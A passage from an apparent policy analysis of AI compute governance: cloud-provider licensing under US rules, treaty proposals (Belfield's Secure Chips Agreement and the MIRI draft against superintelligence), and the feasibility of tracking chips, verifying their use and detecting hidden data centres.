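Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn 61% of cloud revenue, so American officials can reach most of the market through three companies. A large provider also sees more of each customer's work than a small one. If a Chinese developer needs 7,000 H100s and can rent from only one company, that company sees an order more than nine times the licensing threshold. If the developer splits the order equally among ten unconnected providers, each supplies 700 and none needs a licence. The developer could not easily use the ten sites for one large training run, but it could use them to train ten smaller models or serve its users.

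Smaller providers make such splitting easier. Companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out AI chips, and Southeast Asia has many lesser-known firms. One of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, is at the centre of one of the largest suspected diversion cases. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to restrict the company.

Whether these small providers matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Providers with 1% of that could supply 266 customers with 758 H100-equivalents each. An agreement to deny China any significant computing power would therefore have to include even very small clouds. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, and small providers could not supply that many unnoticed. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs could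 therefore work with a handful of cloud companies, provided that developers with their own data centres also took part.

Nearly all small providers want more American-designed chips, and BIS relies on this when it threatens their future supplies. This lets it use the concentration in chip design to control a much more fragmented rental market. The threat is weaker against a provider that already has all the chips it needs or can switch to Huawei's processors, although Huawei has few to spare and BIS has warned that using those processors anywhere may break American rules.

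State-backed clouds are easy to identify, and the United States can negotiate with their owners directly, but penalties against them are harder to impose. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Holland & Knight reports that chips for the Emirates still need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. If G42 or Humain broke its conditions, the United States would have to confront a government that is also a security partner and a large investor, whereas putting a small reseller on the Entity List would do little diplomatic harm.

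### Privacy, sovereignty and the power of providers

Customers may object to a cloud company monitoring their work and reporting it to a government. The threshold weakens this objection because few customers are large enough to reach it. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. Identity checks and usage records also reveal much less than inspecting code would. The objection is stronger if regulators want to know what a model was trained on, or whether a system described as a video recommender really is one. Ownership checks also have to cover customers below the threshold, because a provider must know which customers are Chinese before it can add up their use.

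Foreign governments also have reason to object because American rules now govern a transaction between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, even if neither has dealt directly with the United States. Heim and colleagues anticipated that oversight could make American clouds less attractive abroad, especially to public bodies, and that AI work would move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted similar ones. The November rule reduces the incentive to move by applying worldwide, but other governments did not consent to it and so have little reason to help BIS verify what data centres report.

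Oversight could also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. A large provider can spread the cost of lawyers and ownership checks over many customers, while a small one may refuse anyone with a connection to China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with some of the AI developers that rent from them, and detailed usage reports could reveal a rival's plans. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because the duties would apply only to very large workloads. This is reasonable for a rule on training runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so for one that takes effect at $13 million a year and also requires checks on smaller customers.

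An agreement could meet some of these objections by having each host government collect reports from its own data centres and share only the cases above an agreed threshold. Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement could be a start. In return, the United States could offer to remove a country from the licence list, as BIS has already hinted in its review policy. Governments would also have to compare customer lists in some form, because no single government could detect an order split among providers in different countries. The reports would be only as reliable as the ownership records behind them, a problem banks have faced for decades when looking for shell companies. A partner that opened its data centres' records to American officials could fairly ask the United States to apply the same checks to Chinese customers of data centres in Virginia.

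## What treaty proposals and feasibility studies say could be verified

The new American rule on rented compute relies on data centres to identify their customers. Rival governments that agreed to limit their computing would want evidence that did not come from the other side. Two proposals describe how they could get it. In the first, a few allied suppliers would set conditions for everyone who buys chips. In the second, the United States and China would limit themselves and then bring in the rest of the world.

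### Two proposals and the members they need

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check whether each country enforced them. As an incentive to comply, only countries that met the standards could import large quantities of the best AI chips.

Belfield thinks only five members would have to take an active part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects the agency to start without China, because of general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage.

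The agreement would expand in four phases. In the first, each advanced chip would get an identifier, and companies would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. The second phase would add random audits and a chain of custody, under which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. In the third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. In the fourth, members would begin withholding chips from countries outside the agency.

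The plan depends on buyers needing a steady supply. Belfield argues that nobody can stockpile the best chips for long, because each generation is soon out of date. This argument holds for a country that wants to compete with the leading developers, but it is weaker for one that only needs as much computing power as they had a few years ago. Belfield also described diversion as relatively small in September 2024, which is harder to maintain given later estimates of several hundred thousand diverted H100-equivalents.

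Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, which is narrower than the US government's official definition.

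The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join under its rules. Taiwan could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at half its peak 8-bit speed could reach the 10²² threshold in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

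These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft |
|---|---|---|
| Essential members | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | United States and China at first; eventually almost every country |
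| What it limits | Exports of the best AI chips; national rules cover their use | Training, chip clusters, chip production and some research |
| Thresholds | "Large quantities" of chips, with no number; 10²⁶ operations in the national rules | Approval above 10²² operations and a ban above 10²⁴; monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Non-members | No large imports of the best chips until they comply | No chips or chipmaking equipment; sanctions, and force as a last resort, if they pursue superintelligence |
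| Assumption about supply | A few allied countries will keep control of the chokepoints | A narrow supply chain lets inspectors follow every new chip |

Belfield's plan depends more on a concentrated chip supply chain than Scher and colleagues' does, because its main sanction is the suppliers' refusal to sell. It would also be weakened more if China built its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips, but their plan would put the factories that make them under inspection. The United States and China would both have to agree to that plan.

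The agreement would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Other members would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. Under the current draft, the United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both governments all the information the agreement's technical body collects, and by leaving each free to gather its own intelligence and to act alone against a dangerous project. Between these two leading members, the agreement would have to be enforced by the threat of retaliation, which would not need a council decision.

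### From the factory to the finished computation

Both proposals need inspectors to follow chips through the same steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of doing so by how close they were to use in April 2026. An earlier review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that most methods need years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do the same job sooner.

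Inspectors would count chips by monitoring the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then following the parts through packaging, testing and server assembly. AI chips are fairly easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips at 14 nanometres or finer. Ansari thinks governments can already monitor such plants and restrict their equipment, but that a complete system of production controls still needs engineering work.

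Each chip needs an entry in a registry that records every change of owner or location. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days to register their existing clusters. It requires them to update the list every 90 days and requires two weeks' notice of any transfer. Ansari judges that a chip registry needs engineering but no new science.

A registry is only as good as the audits behind it. Belfield expects random checks to be enough, and for large diversions the arithmetic supports him. Suppose an inspector looks for 150 chips picked at random from the register. If 2% of the registered chips are missing, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

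1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 0.2% are missing, the chance drops to 26%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 0.2% is 200 chips, more than twelve times the number that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. Audits thorough enough for an agreement about very large clusters would therefore not be thorough enough for one that also covers small clusters.

Location checks could reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a millisecond must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds, not the few microseconds Belfield gives, so the difference is much easier to measure than he suggests. Ansari quotes an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less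 than $1 million over several years.

The timing is easier than protecting the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips probably don't protect this key well enough against a determined government. Ansari therefore rates a software version as close to use and a tamper-resistant version as still needing research.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips, install cameras and return to see whether anything had moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. However, visits take a lot of labour and do not alone provide a continuous record of what the chips compute.

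Checking that compute is used as declared is by far the hardest step. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signs. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were prohibited runs, and the software classified 95% of both prohibited and lawful jobs correctly, it would flag nine or ten prohibited jobs and about 50 lawful ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who were trying to mislead it.

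Another approach limits what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run models for users but could not efficiently contribute to a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful, partly because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with those of leading developers, so the disagreement may be mostly about how fast the technique will improve.

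Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. Chips that count their own operations would be less intrusive. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the chips would take another four years to become widespread.

| Step | Usable in April 2026 | Needs engineering | Needs research, or only a concept |
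|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory | Watching plants; restricting equipment | Full production controls | Physical "fingerprints" in each chip |
| Registering transfers | Comparing customs records | A registry of individual chips | – |
| Confirming location | Visits | Timed replies, using software | Chips that resist tampering by a state |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits and cameras | – | Inspections able to uncover elaborate deception |
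| Checking declared use | Billing records; classifying the work of cooperative operators | Classifying the work of uncooperative ones | Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; joint approval of each run |

Rival governments would most want the methods in the right-hand column, but Ansari warns that these may arrive too late. If companies had begun work in April 2026, chips that count their own operations would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, when China may already be making chips with its own EUV machines. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They expect secure monitoring mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, but think engineers could add them to existing chips within another one or two years, provided that governments were already tracking the chips.

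Until then, the draft's fallback is to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Limits on use can therefore be verified with today's methods, but governments would have to either accept foreign inspectors beside their chips or lose the computing power.

### Where detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 analysis divides verification into three problems: keeping monitored chips compliant, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden capacity. The eight proposals they compare focus most on chips already under monitoring. Four of the eight cap training, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

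They consider the first sub-problem solvable at any ceiling because inspectors know where the monitored chips are. A lower ceiling covers more facilities and costs more, but it does not make a known chip harder to monitor. In the worst case, officials can cut power to the whole site.

Concentrated supply also makes the second sub-problem tractable, because inspectors can follow each new chip from a small number of factories. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Secret factories would be a concern only if much simpler chips were enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even those factories would be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

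Both conclusions depend on a government's ability to switch off a data centre or close a chip plant as a last resort. A government that hesitates to take such drastic steps would have to rely on the unfinished methods in the table. The conclusion about new chips also holds only if every significant producer takes part. Without China in the agreement, the roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei aimed to produce in 2026 would go into unmonitored data centres.

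Verification would fail first at finding hidden computing capacity. Epoch AI's survey of large sites had located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million chips. Most of the other 17 million or so are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that their owners would declare. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records.

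Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. A program that one researcher wrote to recognise data centres from above found every facility larger than 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that the program always misses small ones, since a program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

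Cooling equipment gives a sounder reason to expect that data centres below that size will be hard to detect. A 10 MW data centre may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. A cooling tower beside a small building is a useful clue because, in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

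### From a threshold to a building

A worked example shows how quickly a site can pass from the first of these sizes to the last. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer wants to finish in 100 days. An H100 at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 8.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer needs

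10²⁶ ÷ (8.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 11,700 H100s.

These chips draw about 12 MW at one kilowatt each, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, or closer to 16 MW with a more generous allowance for servers and cooling. Better training methods could cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, and later by another ten.

| Operations needed | H100s for 100 days | Power | What an observer could see | Data centres worldwide in that size range or above |
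|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 12 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,170 | 1.2 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital | Up to 30,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 117 | 0.12 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

The first reduction removes the most visible sign, the cooling plant, and makes electricity records less useful. A power company would notice a constant load of 12 MW, although a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can look similar. A load of 1.2 MW could belong to a cold store or a large hotel. After the second reduction, the site uses no more power than many ordinary businesses, of which the United States alone has millions.

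Smaller sites also employ fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. The same stock of unaccounted-for chips could also equip more small sites than large ones. A million H100s could supply about 85 training runs at the first level, 850 at the second and 8,500 at the third. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would have to know roughly where to look before requesting one.

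Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall tenfold in about two years and one month. After little more than four years, inspectors under an agreement designed to find 12 MW sites would have to look for sites that fit in a shipping container.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think the agreement could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

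The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues is hundreds of times smaller than the size at which satellite detection works well. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and concede that clusters of 16 will probably be hard to find. Their plan relies on each country's own police, reporting laws and access to chip distributors' sales records to find the small clusters. That is reasonable if private owners are hiding chips from their government, but it gives a rival country little assurance if the government itself is hiding them. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering the chips together may not provide enough assurance in that case.

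Governments could instead limit only what they can detect, as the 1963 test-ban treaty did by leaving out underground nuclear explosions. On the assumptions above, though, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 85 times the level at which the draft bans training. An agreement that outsiders could check with satellites alone would permit training runs that Scher and colleagues consider far too large.

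Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. The possibility of spreading training over several sites strengthens their case, because a search for large buildings would miss a group of medium-sized ones working together. Tracking works best if it starts before the chips disperse, and it cannot recover the history of chips that companies sold years ago, when there was no registry.

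Even a complete technical solution would cover only part of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not whether the United States and China would trust each other's domestic checks or what should happen when inspectors find a violation. They acknowledge that nontechnical obstacles like these may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

### Objections and the proposers' replies

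The compute needed to train a capable model falls over time, which is a serious objection to any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as hardware. Members would ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, while medical and other specialised AI research could continue. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because a single invention can sharply reduce the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

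Supplier concentration does little to help enforce such a ban, because people can develop new ideas without a factory. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could plausibly keep in touch with many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely different approach to AI unnoticed.

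Inspections would be intrusive because data centres hold trade secrets, private messages and sometimes military work. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. He proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. They recognise that other members may find this unfair, and it would also produce weaker evidence about the sites that rivals worry about most.

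Few governments want such an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and they want to have their draft ready if that changes. In the meantime they suggest smaller steps, such as locating chips, setting up hotlines and developing security features for hardware. Their case depends on the view that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Many researchers put the risk lower, and a government that agreed with them would see a ban on training as a large sacrifice for little benefit. Belfield's plan requires less agreement about the danger, because a country that does not share the suppliers' fears may still want their chips.

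Both plans would concentrate power over AI. Belfield expects critics to compare his agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some countries to have nuclear weapons but not others. He also thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the conditions. He replies that American export controls already restrict buyers worldwide, and that his agreement would at least set out how they could regain access. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a country could meet every condition and still depend on five suppliers to acknowledge that it had.

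Scher and colleagues respond to the more general objection that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company succeeded in building superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close enough and controllable enough for someone to seize power with it. Someone who doubts that would think the surveillance does certain harm in exchange for speculative protection.

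Remote shutdown raises the most serious concerns about power, because some designs would make a chip stop working unless foreign authorities regularly renewed its licence. Suppliers could then disable chips they had already sold, which ordinary export controls don't allow. Owning such a chip would give a buyer little more security than renting one. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give others this leverage, even if engineers could make the mechanism secure. Requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.
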